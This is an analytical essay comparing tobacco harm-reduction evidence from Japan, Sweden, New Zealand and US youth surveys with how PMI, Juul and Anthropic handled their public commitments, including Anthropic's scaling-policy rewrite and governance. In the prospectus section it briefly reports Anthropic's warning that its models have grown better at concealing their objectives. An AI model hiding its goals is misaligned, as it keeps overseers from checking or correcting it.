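Unlike light cigarettes, smokeless products could spare smokers much of the harm, but only if people give up cigarettes for them. Japan is the largest test so far, because heated tobacco grew from almost nothing to nearly a quarter of the country's tobacco market in about four years.

### Japan's cigarette sales

PMI began selling IQOS in the city of Nagoya in 2014 and across Japan in 2015. Cummings, Nahhas and Sweanor (2020), in *What Is Accounting for the Rapid Decline in Cigarette Sales in Japan?*, compiled national sales from an industry association's figures and PMI's earnings reports:

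| Year | Cigarettes (billion sticks) | Heated tobacco (billion sticks) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 195.3 | n/a | 195.3 |
| 2015 | 182.3 | n/a | 182.3 |
| 2016 | 173.8 | 5.1 | 179.0 |
| 2017 | 151.2 | 20.3 | 171.5 |
| 2018 | 132.7 | 34.6 | 167.3 |
| 2019 | 120.9 | 37.1 | 158.1 |

Between 2011 and 2015, cigarette sales fell by about 1.7% a year. At that rate, Japan would have bought about 170 billion cigarettes in 2019. It bought 49 billion fewer, and sales of heated tobacco were equal to about three-quarters of that gap. (Cummings and colleagues report steeper declines from a fitted trend, 3.1% a year before 2016 and 16.4% after, but their own sales table implies about 1.7% and 11%.)

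*Recent Trends in Cigarette and HTP Use in Japan* (Issabakhsh, Gravely and colleagues, 2025), a review of 25 studies, reports that cigarette sales per person fell by 1.5% a year from 2011 to 2015, 10.5% a year from 2015 to 2018, and 7.3% a year from 2018 to 2023. Growth in heated tobacco slowed much more sharply after 2018, from 149% a year to 8%, according to *Trends and transition dynamics of heated tobacco product use in Japan, 2015–2025* (Odani and Tabuchi, 2026). From 2015 to 2018, the increase in heated tobacco equaled about 70% of the fall in cigarettes. At the later rates, it would equal only about 40% of the fall over the next five years, so something else must also have been reducing cigarette sales.

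The timing of the early decline suggests that heated tobacco was a cause. IQOS reached different parts of Japan at different times, and one of the reviewed studies found that cigarette sales began to fall in each area when it arrived. A national tax increase would have affected every area at once. But *Heated tobacco products for smoking cessation and reducing smoking prevalence* (Tattan-Birch, Hartmann-Boyce and colleagues, 2022) rates the sales evidence as very low certainty, because other factors could have caused the decline and because sales measure smoking only indirectly.

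### Why surveys give different answers

Cigarette sales can fall even when the number of smokers doesn't. If every smoker in a town replaces a third of their cigarettes with heated tobacco sticks, cigarette sales there fall by a third, but none of them has quit smoking.

Odani and Tabuchi used an internet survey of adults aged 18 to 69, with more than 161,000 responses between 2015 and 2025. The share who smoked cigarettes and didn't use heated tobacco fell from 19.9% to 10.9%. But the share who used both rose from 0.1% to 8.4%, so the share who smoked any cigarettes fell only from 20.0% to 19.3%. Another 6.5% used heated tobacco alone in 2025, so the share who used either product rose from about 20% to about 26%. By these figures, heated tobacco largely added to cigarettes rather than replacing them.

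Mizuno, Inoura and colleagues got a very different result in *Nationwide trends in cigarette, heated tobacco product, e‐cigarette, and multiple‐product use* (2026). They drew random samples of people aged 15 to 64 from Japan's register of residents every two years from 2017 to 2025.

| Used in the past 30 days | Internet survey, 2017 | Internet survey, 2025 | Random sample, 2017 | Random sample, 2025 |
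|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any cigarettes | 20.8% | 19.3% | 20.7% | 12.3% |
| Any heated tobacco | 3.3% | 14.9% | 5.3% | 11.7% |
| Both | 2.6% | 8.4% | 2.5% | 4.1% |
| Any tobacco* | 21.5% | 25.8% | 24.3% | 21.0% |

*The internet figures cover only cigarettes and heated tobacco. The random-sample figures also include e-cigarettes, cigars and other products.

Smoking rates in the two surveys were almost the same in 2017 but seven percentage points apart by 2025. In the random sample, smoking fell by 8.4 points, the share using heated tobacco without cigarettes rose by about 4.8 points, and total tobacco use fell by 3.3 points. Each wave surveyed different people, so these changes can't prove who switched, but they are what we would expect if more than half of the decline in smoking came from replacement.

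Judging by cigarette sales, the internet survey probably overstates how many people still smoke. In 2015, 20 of every 100 adults smoked. If we count the average amount each of them smoked as one unit, sales fell by a third, from 20 units to about 13 in 2019. In the internet survey, 12.1% of adults that year smoked but didn't use heated tobacco, and at the 2015 rate they would have smoked about 12 units. That leaves about 1 unit for the 7.5% who used both, so a dual user would have to smoke about a seventh as much as an ordinary smoker. Some may really smoke that little, since one cigarette in 30 days is enough to count, and other smokers may have cut down too, which would explain part of the gap.

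The share of internet survey respondents who had never used either product fell from 57.8% to 46.1% over the decade, which is also odd because cigarette sales were falling quickly. The kinds of people who answer the survey may have changed.

Issabakhsh and colleagues describe several ways surveys can go wrong. Internet panels tend to include too many people who live alone, who may be more likely to use heated tobacco while still smoking. Japan's long-running government health survey interviews households and may include too many people who live with their families. Since 2018, respondents have had to say whether they smoke tobacco before saying which products they use. Researchers have found that many Japanese tobacco users deny using tobacco until someone asks about specific products, so this survey may miss some smokers. Its estimate of the cigarette smoking rate fell from 18% in 2018 to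 13% in 2019, a drop that is hard to believe for a single year.

Estimates also depend on who counts as a user. The government survey counts people who smoke every day or some days, and the internet surveys usually count anyone who has smoked in the past 30 days. Some industry studies count only people who have used a product at least 100 times. Two analyses of the same internet survey put cigarette smoking in 2022 at 19.4% and 14%, apparently because one left out people who also used other products such as e-cigarettes.

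The random sample avoids the bias of relying on volunteers, but only 57% of the people selected ended up in the analysis. Respondents could also answer online from 2021 onward, and when Mizuno and colleagues adjusted for this, the decline in smoking between 2021 and 2025 was no longer statistically significant. The earlier drop, from 20.7% in 2017 to 17.7% in 2019, was measured using only paper questionnaires. Together with the sales figures, this makes it likely that the number of smokers really fell in the early years.

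### Who uses heated tobacco

The trend in dual use depends on whether it is measured among smokers or among heated tobacco users. In the random sample, the share of smokers who also used heated tobacco rose from 12% in 2017 to 33% in 2025. But the share of heated tobacco users who still smoked fell from 47% to 35%, because many more people were using heated tobacco alone. In the internet survey, 56% of heated tobacco users still smoked in 2025.

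PMI says 70% of its smoke-free customers worldwide have given up cigarettes. In Japan, 65% of heated tobacco users in the random sample and 44% in the internet survey didn't smoke. Some of these people had never smoked or had quit before they tried heated tobacco, so the share who replaced cigarettes with it must be lower. On the internet survey's figures, the earlier harm formula implies that heated tobacco would reduce total harm only if it were less than 44% as harmful as smoking, ignoring any benefit to dual users who cut down. Cutting down helps less than people might expect, because even a few cigarettes a day carry much of the heart-disease risk of a full pack.

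Odani and Tabuchi also followed individuals from one year to the next. From 2019 to 2025, about 2.7% of people who smoked but did not use heated tobacco switched completely to it within a year, while 11.0% began using both. A year later, 22.0% reported using neither. That last figure is suspiciously high, since Tattan-Birch and colleagues note that only 3% to 10% of serious attempts to quit last a year. Some respondents were probably occasional smokers or answered inconsistently.

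The source of new users changed too. Through 2018, about two-thirds of people starting heated tobacco were cigarette smokers. After that, about 45% were. Another 40% had used cigarettes or heated tobacco in the past but weren't currently using either, and 15% had never used either. Some of the returning users were ex-smokers who might otherwise have stayed off tobacco, and others had taken a break from heated tobacco. Only 1.4% of people who had never smoked cigarettes were using heated tobacco in 2025, so in Japan the possible harm to ex-smokers is a bigger concern than uptake among never-smokers.

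### Taxes and indoor rules

Japanese law gave heated tobacco some advantages over cigarettes. The government taxed it less at first, but tobacco taxes rose between 2018 and 2021, and the price difference narrowed. In 2020, a revised health law tightened the rules on indoor smoking but let people use heated tobacco in rooms set aside for it.

Higher taxes, stricter indoor rules and the pandemic could all have reduced smoking after 2018, so the whole decline in cigarette sales can't be attributed to heated tobacco. But most of the early fall came before these changes, which strengthens the case that heated tobacco caused much of it. The indoor rules may also have encouraged dual use. A smoker who would have gone without a cigarette at work, and might eventually have quit, could now use IQOS indoors and smoke outside.

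The tax difference makes it harder to predict what would happen elsewhere. Some smokers may have switched because heated tobacco was cheaper or easier to use indoors, and fewer would probably switch in a country that taxes and regulates the two products alike. Japan also doesn't allow ordinary retail sales of nicotine e-cigarettes, so heated tobacco had little competition as an alternative to smoking. Where vaping is common, heated tobacco might attract people who would otherwise have switched to e-cigarettes.

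### What trials show

Randomized trials address the counterfactual directly by assigning similar smokers to different products by chance and counting how many quit. Cochrane, an international network that combines results from medical trials, updated its review of e-cigarettes in August 2026. The review, *Can electronic cigarettes help people stop smoking*, covers 80 studies with 29,861 adult smokers.

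CED Clinic's *What the Latest Evidence Shows About Nicotine E-Cigarettes for Smoking Cessation* (2026) reports on 11 trials, with 4,114 people, that compared nicotine e-cigarettes with nicotine replacement therapy such as patches and gum. People assigned e-cigarettes were 61% more likely to stop smoking for at least six months (95% confidence interval 23% to 112%). Cochrane rates this as high-certainty evidence. About 10 in 100 people quit with e-cigarettes, compared with about 6 in 100 with nicotine replacement.

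Nicotine e-cigarettes probably also help more people quit smoking than e-cigarettes without nicotine, about 8 in 100 rather than 6. They seem to work better than counseling alone or no help, but that evidence is less certain because people knew which treatment they were getting. Eight of the 75 studies that reported their funding had tobacco or vaping industry support, and leaving these out didn't change the conclusions.

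The four extra quitters in each hundred are strong evidence of replacement, because without e-cigarettes they would probably have kept smoking. But about 90 of every hundred people assigned e-cigarettes hadn't quit, and some of them may have become dual users. *The Effect of 12-Week e-Cigarette Use on Smoking Abstinence at 1 Year* reports that a year after the trial began, 23.6% of people assigned nicotine e-cigarettes and counseling hadn't smoked in the past week, versus 9.9% of those assigned counseling alone. Fewer than 4% in any group had avoided smoking for the whole year, which suggests that people easily go back and forth between smoking and not smoking.

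Vaping's advantage may also be smaller against the best alternative treatment. A pharmacist quoted in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Vapes more effective than other smoking cessation methods, Cochrane review finds* (2026) points out that the trials used varied kinds of nicotine replacement. The trials therefore don't show that vaping beats a patch combined with a faster-acting product and counseling.

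Results outside trials are less encouraging. *Switching to alternative tobacco products during unsuccessful smoking quit attempts* cites American data from 2013 to 2017 in which recent quitters who had switched to e-cigarettes were no less likely than others to relapse. But people outside trials choose their own method, and those who choose e-cigarettes may be more addicted or may have failed with other methods. The trials are therefore better evidence that e-cigarettes can help someone quit, though they don't show how many people who buy e-cigarettes are trying to quit.

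The evidence for heated tobacco is much weaker. Tattan-Birch and colleagues found no trials that measured whether it helped people quit smoking. They found 11 safety trials with 2,666 participants, but tobacco companies funded all of them, and the typical trial lasted only 13 weeks.

*Comparing the Effectiveness, Tolerability, and Acceptability of Heated Tobacco Products* later tested IQOS against refillable e-cigarettes in smokers who didn't intend to quit. Between weeks 4 and 12, 39.1% of the IQOS group and 30.8% of the e-cigarette group didn't smoke, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. These rates are high for people who didn't plan to stop, but everyone got a new product and motivational counseling. The trial can't show how many would have stopped without a product because every group received one, and 12 weeks is too short to show whether the change lasted.

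### Sweden and New Zealand

Sweden has the longest record of replacement. The European Union bans the sale of snus, but Sweden got an exemption when it joined in 1995. About a fifth of Swedish men use snus every day. About 5% or 6% of Swedish adults smoke daily, one of the lowest rates in Europe, and Swedish men have some of Europe's lowest death rates from lung cancer.

Over several decades, many Swedish men moved from cigarettes to snus, and younger men often took up snus and never smoked. Snus can't explain the whole decline in smoking, because smoking fell to a similarly low level among Swedish women, far fewer of whom used snus. Taxes, smoking bans and changing attitudes must also have played a part. Sweden is strong evidence that a smokeless product can replace cigarettes on a large scale, but weaker evidence about safety-branded companies, because snus was an old national habit that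 no new firm had to introduce.

New Zealand changed much faster. Nicotine e-cigarettes went on open sale there in 2018, and Parliament passed a law to regulate them in 2020. In the national health survey, daily smoking among adults fell from about 16% in 2011/12 to about 7% in 2023/24, while daily vaping rose from about 1% in 2015/16 to about 11%. New Zealand had also raised tobacco taxes steeply every year for a decade, which makes the effect of vaping harder to isolate. But smoking fell a lot further after the last of those increases in 2020.

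Australia is a useful comparison because it taxed cigarettes even more heavily but required a prescription for nicotine e-cigarettes for most of this period. Smoking fell more slowly there. This supports the view that e-cigarettes replaced cigarettes but doesn't prove it, because the countries differ in other ways and many Australians bought e-cigarettes illegally.

The downside in New Zealand was that many teenagers took up vaping. At the peak, in 2022 and 2023, about one in ten 14- and 15-year-olds vaped every day. Only about 1% smoked daily, and smoking was already rare at that age before vaping took off, so most of the daily vapers would probably not have become regular smokers by that age if vapes had not been available.

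### American teenagers and the gateway dispute

In the United States, youth vaping peaked in 2019, when 27.5% of high school students, and about 20% of middle and high school students combined, told the National Youth Tobacco Survey they had vaped in the past 30 days. By 2025 the combined figure had fallen to 5.2%, or about 1.4 million students, according to *E-Cigarette and Nicotine Pouch Use Among Youth, United States, 2025* (Seaman Jones, Cordova and Hoffmeyer, 2026). Use of nicotine pouches, another newer product, had reached 1.7%. Even Glantz, a longtime critic of e-cigarettes, reports in *Pediatrics publishes 2025 NYTS results that highlight problems with FDA’s permissive policy* (2026) that overall tobacco use among young people is still declining.

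Only 36% of invited schools took part in 2025, which makes the exact figures less reliable. The fall since 2019 is probably too large for low participation alone to explain. However, more than a quarter of the students who still vape do so every day, so a good part of the remaining use looks like addiction rather than experimentation.

Most of these students don't use products from the big tobacco companies. Among those who vape, 64% had used Geek Bar, a Chinese brand, and 16% had used Vuse, which belongs to the cigarette maker R.J. Reynolds. But about 69% of students who use pouches had used ZYN, which PMI, another cigarette maker, acquired when it bought Swedish Match.

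Researchers disagree about whether vaping leads teenagers to smoke. Studies that follow teenagers over time have repeatedly found that those who vape are several times as likely as others to start smoking later. Vaping could cause this by addicting them to nicotine or getting them used to inhaling. But teenagers who are drawn to risk, or whose friends smoke, are more likely to try both products. Researchers can adjust for the differences they measure, but unmeasured differences could still explain part of the link.

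National trends limit how large this gateway effect could be. If vaping had turned one in ten of the students who vaped in 2019 into smokers, that alone would have added 2 percentage points to a student smoking rate of about 4%. Instead, the rate kept falling and reached 1.4% by 2025, according to Goodlede's *U.S. youth smoking hits historic low of 1.4%*. Many students from 2019 had left school by then, but smoking also fell among young American adults.

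A smaller effect could still be hidden in these figures. If vaping turned one in ten of today's student vapers into smokers, it would add about half a percentage point to the student smoking rate, which is more than a third of the current rate. Vaping may also have kept other teenagers away from cigarettes, and the two effects could partly cancel out. The trends make it very unlikely that vaping caused a large net increase in youth smoking. But millions of teenagers took up vaping around 2019, far more than could plausibly have been about to start smoking, so for most of them vaping added nicotine use rather than replacing cigarettes.

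The evidence on heated tobacco has a similar problem. Issabakhsh and colleagues describe a Japanese study in which people who had never smoked, or had quit long ago, were more likely to start or resume smoking if they used heated tobacco, but people who had quit recently were not. Issabakhsh and colleagues doubt that heated tobacco is a gateway to cigarettes, because few people who have never smoked use it.

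### What is still unknown about long-term risk

Snus has the longest safety record, and it doesn't appear to cause lung cancer. But pooled Swedish studies of men who had never smoked found that snus users died at a rate about a quarter higher than men who used no tobacco. Other habits may explain some of the difference. If snus caused even half of it, the earlier estimate that smokeless tobacco is 50 to 100 times less hazardous than smoking would be too optimistic, though snus would still be far safer than cigarettes.

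E-cigarettes have been common for less than twenty years, and few trials follow users for more than two years. Cochrane finds that serious health problems are probably about as common with e-cigarettes as with nicotine replacement, but the trials are too small and short to detect a rise in cancer or chronic lung disease. Senior author Jamie Hartmann-Boyce told The Pharmaceutical Journal that there is "very strong evidence" that regulated e-cigarettes are substantially less harmful than smoking. That conclusion is based mainly on measurements of what users inhale and what is in their bodies, and it doesn't cover illegal products, whose contents can vary widely.

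Heated tobacco is the most uncertain of the three. In the trials that Tattan-Birch and colleagues reviewed, people assigned to it had roughly half as much carbon monoxide and half as much of a tobacco carcinogen's by-product in their bodies as people who kept smoking. This is an improvement on light cigarettes, but people who tried to give up tobacco altogether had less of the carcinogen's by-product than those using heated tobacco.

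Lower exposure doesn't guarantee a proportional fall in disease. Mizuno and colleagues cite Glantz's analysis of PMI's own data, which found no detectable difference between IQOS users and smokers in signs of damage such as inflammation. A short trial could easily miss a gradual improvement, so this is weak evidence that IQOS is as harmful as smoking. But it means nobody can yet say confidently whether heated tobacco carries a tenth of the risk of cigarettes or half.

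Even decades of health data may not settle how harmful vaping and heated tobacco are, because most adults who use them smoked for years first, and cigarettes will have caused some of the cancers they develop in the 2030s. The clearest evidence will come from people who have used the newer products but never smoked, including many of the American teenagers who started vaping around 2019.

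## Whether the firms kept their own promises

PMI, Juul and Anthropic each made promises that would eventually cost them money to keep. PMI said it would ship fewer cigarettes, and Juul said it wanted to rid the world of them. Anthropic said it would stop building more powerful models if its safeguards weren't ready, but it rewrote that promise before it had to act on it.

### PMI's cigarette target

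In 2020 PMI set what it called an aspirational target of cutting its shipments to 550 billion cigarettes a year by 2025. It reported shipping 607.4 billion in 2025, about 10% above the target (Philip Morris International, 2026).

The target wasn't demanding. PMI's shipments had already fallen from about 847 billion in 2015 to about 707 billion in 2019, or roughly 4.4% a year. At that rate, PMI would have shipped about 540 billion in 2025. Public-health researchers tested this by applying three statistical models to PMI's quarterly figures from 2008 to 2023. One fitted a straight line, another predicted each quarter from earlier quarters and its own recent errors, and the third separated seasonal changes from the underlying trend and gave recent quarters more weight. In all three, PMI would easily have met the target by continuing as before. Instead, the decline almost stopped after the announcement,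 and the change was too sharp to be due to chance.

PMI has a partial defense, because cigarette sales worldwide also stopped falling around 2020. Some of its expected decline also came early, because its shipments dropped by about 11% in 2020, when few people were traveling and buying duty-free during the pandemic. But after that drop, PMI needed to cut shipments by only about 2.6% a year to meet its target, and it cut them by about 0.7%.

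PMI made much more progress in some regions than in others. In the last quarter of 2025, its cigarette shipments fell by 10.5% in the region that includes Japan and Australia and by 3.9% in Europe. They fell by only 0.2% in the region that covers South and Southeast Asia, much of the former Soviet Union, the Middle East and Africa. That region took 57% of PMI's cigarettes. Heated tobacco sales there grew by about 20%, but PMI still shipped nine cigarettes to the region for every stick of heated tobacco.

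Worldwide, PMI shipped about 20 billion more units of smoke-free products in 2025 than in 2024, and only about 9 billion fewer cigarettes. Its smoke-free business can therefore grow without its cigarette business shrinking much. The smoke-free products may still have replaced cigarettes, because some of the new customers may have been smoking other companies' brands.

The share of revenue from smoke-free products is a poor measure of PMI's promise because it can rise without anyone smoking less. The share reached 41.5% in 2025, short of the majority PMI said in 2021 that it was aiming for. If PMI doubled its smoke-free revenue and sold as many cigarettes as before at the same price, the share would rise to about 59%. Revenue from smoked tobacco grew by 2.5% in 2025 because PMI raised prices. Higher prices discourage smoking, but they also make each remaining smoker more valuable to the company.

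Edwards and Hoek (2026), in *PMI's 2025 results for cigarette shipments debunk 'smoke-free world' rhetoric*, argue that these results cast doubt on PMI's claim to be transforming itself. They are applying a standard that PMI helped to create. They report that in 2018 a foundation set up by PMI launched an index of tobacco companies' progress, with phasing out smoked tobacco as a core measure.

Nevena Crljenko, a vice president at Philip Morris International (PMI), argues that if PMI stopped making cigarettes, its smokers would just buy another brand. This is the company's best reply, but PMI could keep its factories open and still compete less hard for smokers. Marlboro's share of the cigarette market reached a record 11% in the last quarter of 2025, and PMI listed this among its highlights.

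PMI expects to ship about 3% fewer cigarettes in 2026. At that pace, it would reach its 2025 target in 2029. PMI has declared its 2025 plan complete and replaced it with one for 2030 and beyond, according to Tobacco Reporter's *PMI Releases Value Report 2025, Sets Value Plan 2030+*.

### Juul's promise to replace cigarettes

Juul's founders, James Monsees and Adam Bowen, said they wanted to eliminate cigarettes, and they designed an e-cigarette that could compete with them. Many earlier e-cigarettes gave smokers too little nicotine or irritated their throats. Juul used nicotine salts, which made a strong dose smooth enough to inhale, and the company said each pod held about as much nicotine as a pack of cigarettes. This made Juul a better substitute for smokers, but it also made the product more addictive for people who didn't smoke.

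Juul's first campaign, in 2015, used bright colors, young-looking models, parties with free samples, and social media. Massachusetts alleged in a 2020 lawsuit that Juul had turned down an earlier proposal aimed at adult smokers and that it had bought advertising on websites for children, including Nickelodeon's and Cartoon Network's. Juul later settled without admitting wrongdoing, so no court ruled on these claims.

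By late 2018 Juul had about three-quarters of the American retail market for e-cigarettes, and youth vaping was nearing its peak. Under pressure from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Juul stopped supplying shops with fruit and dessert flavors and closed its Facebook and Instagram accounts. It kept selling mint until November 2019, when new research showed how popular mint was with teenagers. In September 2019 the FDA had warned the company for telling people, including students at a school, that its product was safer than cigarettes, which it was not authorized to claim.

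Altria paid $12.8 billion for a 35% stake in Juul in December 2018. The deal seemed to conflict with Juul's promise, since it made the maker of American Marlboros Juul's largest shareholder. But it also gave Juul better shelf space and a way to advertise to smokers inside cigarette packs. By the end of 2022, Altria valued the stake at $250 million, and in March 2023 it gave up the stake in exchange for rights to some of Juul's heated tobacco technology.

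Much of the damage to Juul came from lawsuits. In 2022 it agreed to pay $438.5 million to more than 30 states and territories, and it settled about 5,000 other cases, brought mostly by individuals, families and school districts. In April 2023 it agreed to pay another $462 million to six states and the District of Columbia.

The FDA ordered Juul's products off the market in June 2022, but a court suspended the order within days, and the agency withdrew it in 2024. In July 2025 the FDA authorized the Juul device with tobacco and menthol pods, concluding that the benefit to adults who switched from cigarettes outweighed the risk to young people. Juul's promise had always depended on that comparison. But youth vaping had fallen far by then, so the decision doesn't vindicate what Juul did from 2015 to 2018, when it sold more flavors and many more teenagers used them.

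### How Anthropic's policy changed

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, linking the safeguards on its models to what the models could do (Anthropic, 2023). The policy set out AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Level 2 covered the Claude models of the time. Level 3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of harms such as a biological attack, and required much stronger protection against misuse and theft. Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release if its models advanced faster than its safeguards.

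Anthropic also wrote in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models wouldn't make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous, although the policy allowed an exception for an extreme emergency. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company said it was adopting the rules "unilaterally" and called the commitment to pause perhaps their most notable feature.

Anthropic loosened some of its promises well before the 2026 rewrite. In October 2024 it widened the emergency exception so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent protection. In the same update, it admitted some small failures to follow its policy, such as finishing one round of tests three days late and leaving out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each level before building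 models that had reached the previous one. In May 2025, the month it first applied Level 3 safeguards, it stopped requiring Level 3 security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people getting around a model's restrictions, not from a few employees stealing it.

Despite these changes, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic removed that wording in February 2026.

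| | Before February 2026 | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards aren't ready | Pause training or delay release, with an exception if rivals are less careful | Delay under specified competitive conditions, and otherwise at Anthropic's discretion |
| Level 3 safeguards | Required | Still required, whatever rivals do |
| Security against state-backed thieves | Required at higher capability levels | Recommended for the whole industry |
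| Longer-term safety work | Set by the requirements of each level | Public goals that Anthropic grades itself on |
| Reports on overall risk | No regular report | Every three to six months |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out two cases in which the company must still delay. The first is when Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic must then make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, and delay as needed until it can, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. The second is when every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, which Anthropic must then match. Neither rule applies if only some of these competitors have strong safeguards.

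Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons for the rewrite. First, its tests were harder to interpret than it expected. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory trials also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished. Second, governments were doing less about safety than it had hoped. Third, a company acting alone might be unable to meet the requirements for more capable models. Anthropic argues that if it paused and others didn't, the least careful developers would set the pace.

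Karnofsky led the rewrite, and Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, adds that the old rules distorted the company's judgment. If Anthropic decided that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it might have to pause for years, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to decide that none had. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions as a result. But two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that its models could do the work of an entry-level researcher. Under the old policy, crossing that threshold would have required it to show how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. The new policy has no such threshold. (Anthropic did publish a report on that risk for its latest model anyway.)

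Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, a research group, disliked the change at first but came to see it more favorably. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, they point out that Anthropic hadn't weakened any safeguard already in place. They had always doubted that the company would pause, and they think admitting its limits is better than keeping a commitment it wouldn't honor. But they also think a pause would have been a credible signal of danger, and that a report that describes the risk as unacceptable but justifies a release won't cause the same alarm.

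Anthropic has since revised the new policy. In April it let its Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. In July it stopped promising to share completely unredacted reports with all regular staff, and now promises to share them with at least 200 employees. Although the July change narrowed access, in 2026 Anthropic has mostly added ways for people to examine its decisions, not rules about what it must decide.

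### What Anthropic has given up

Anthropic has sometimes put caution ahead of commercial advantage. It held back the first Claude in 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and became the best-known AI company in the world. Nobody knows how well an earlier Claude would have sold, but the delay was a commercial risk. Anthropic was much smaller then and had fewer customers and investors to disappoint.

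Anthropic had far more to lose by the time of its dispute with the Pentagon. It would not agree to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, because those purposes could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, finding that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. A divided appeals court upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

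Anthropic's refusal of the contract is good evidence that it will accept a serious loss to keep a limit on how people use its models. It is weaker evidence that the company would slow down, because refusing a contract loses revenue but doesn't directly let a rival build a better model first. The refusal may also have helped Anthropic recruit researchers and win customers who agreed with it. In the same month, Anthropic rewrote its commitment to pause in looser terms.

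### What it told investors

Amodei has criticized tobacco companies for hiding the dangers of their products, and Anthropic disclosed the dangers of its own at length in its October 2026 share prospectus. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words of risk warnings, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. As Nolan reports, Anthropic tells investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." It also says that its models increasingly carry out its safety research and have become better at concealing their objectives, so it may become less able to tell how well aligned they are.

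Including these warnings was less of a sacrifice for Anthropic than it seems. A company that leaves a serious risk out of its prospectus invites lawsuits from shareholders, so its lawyers have good reason to include such warnings. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) even thinks the company played down the danger. In his reading, it mentions extinction only briefly, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, and understates how much it would give up for safety.

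Mowshowitz also finds that Anthropic doesn't intend to slow down alone. It would let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals did, but the rest of Amodei's proposal for pacing would have to apply to the whole industry. Its core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and it says it will lose to its rivals if this fails. This is consistent with the rewritten scaling policy, and an investor who read both documents would have little reason to expect a unilateral pause.

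### Who controls the company now

In November investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, as Anthropic (2026) announced, for a total of about $93.5 billion. They got very little control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes separate classes of shares for different groups:

| Who holds the shares | What they can vote on |
|---|---|
| Public investors | One vote per share on general matters |
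| Mainly strategic business partners | Almost nothing |
| The seven founders, through a joint company | 50.1% of all votes on general matters |
| The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the board |
| Other employees | Certain limited matters |

The founders could outvote all the outside shareholders combined, but they can't choose the trust's directors. The trustees have no financial stake in the company.

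Critics have long doubted that the trust could use its power against the owners' wishes. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* complained that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish it and that the details were secret. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a large enough majority of investors could still end the arrangement. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as now letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. He expects the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely and the trust to take over only if enough of them leave. Even then, he thinks its members look better suited to overseeing a company than to judging AI safety.

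The trust also hadn't fully used its power. The forum writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found that shortly before the listing the trust controlled four of the seven board seats but had left one empty. If its three directors had disagreed with the other three, Amodei, the chief executive, would have broken the tie.

Another modest protection is Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation, whose stated purpose is to develop AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This status shields directors who turn down profit for safety, but it does much less to force them to, because under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce directors' duty to consider the public benefit.

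Under this structure, if Anthropic abandons a safety promise, its founders can't say that shareholders outvoted them. They may still feel pressure from the share price, from employees whose wealth depends on it, and from the company's commitments to buy computing power, which Mowshowitz estimates at roughly $800 billion. Those commitments make it hard for the company to stop selling better models.

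### Bad faith, competitive pressure or new information

A company can break a promise because it never meant to keep it, because competition made keeping it too expensive, or because it learned something that made the promise unwise. Critics of all three firms tend to assume bad faith, and the firms tend to cite new information.

PMI's easy target looks like an attempt to get credit for a decline already happening, though a purely cynical company would have made sure to meet it to avoid embarrassment. PMI may instead have expected the decline to continue and then found that it could make more money by defending its cigarette sales. Its internal forecasts from 2020 would show what it expected, and its later Marlboro marketing budgets would show how hard it tried to sell cigarettes after falling behind. If it spent more in the countries where smoke-free products were weakest, the slow global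 market would be a poor excuse for missing the target.

The best evidence on Juul would be what its managers knew about teenage customers and how soon they acted. If Massachusetts was right that Juul had turned down a campaign for adult smokers, competition doesn't explain the choice very well, because that campaign could also have launched the product. Juul could claim not to know about its teenage customers in 2015, when it had few customers of any age, but not by 2018.

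In Anthropic's case, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute calls the rewrite a strategic announcement that the company is "open for business." The timing gives her view some support, since the rewrite came during the Pentagon dispute and eight months before the prospectus. But Karnofsky says he had been pushing for the change for about a year, so neither event was likely the original reason. Anthropic also made the change openly, before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its promise.

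New information explains only part of the change. Anthropic seems to have learned that its tests couldn't show clearly when a model had become dangerous. That is a good reason to replace fixed thresholds, but not to drop the commitment to pause, since uncertainty about a danger can justify more caution as easily as less. The competitive problem was known by 2023, when METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and developed the idea of these policies with Karnofsky, warned that the policies might slow down careful companies while careless ones rushed ahead. Karnofsky says the rewrite wasn't a response to a recent discovery about regulation, and that he never thought companies should commit to slowing down alone.

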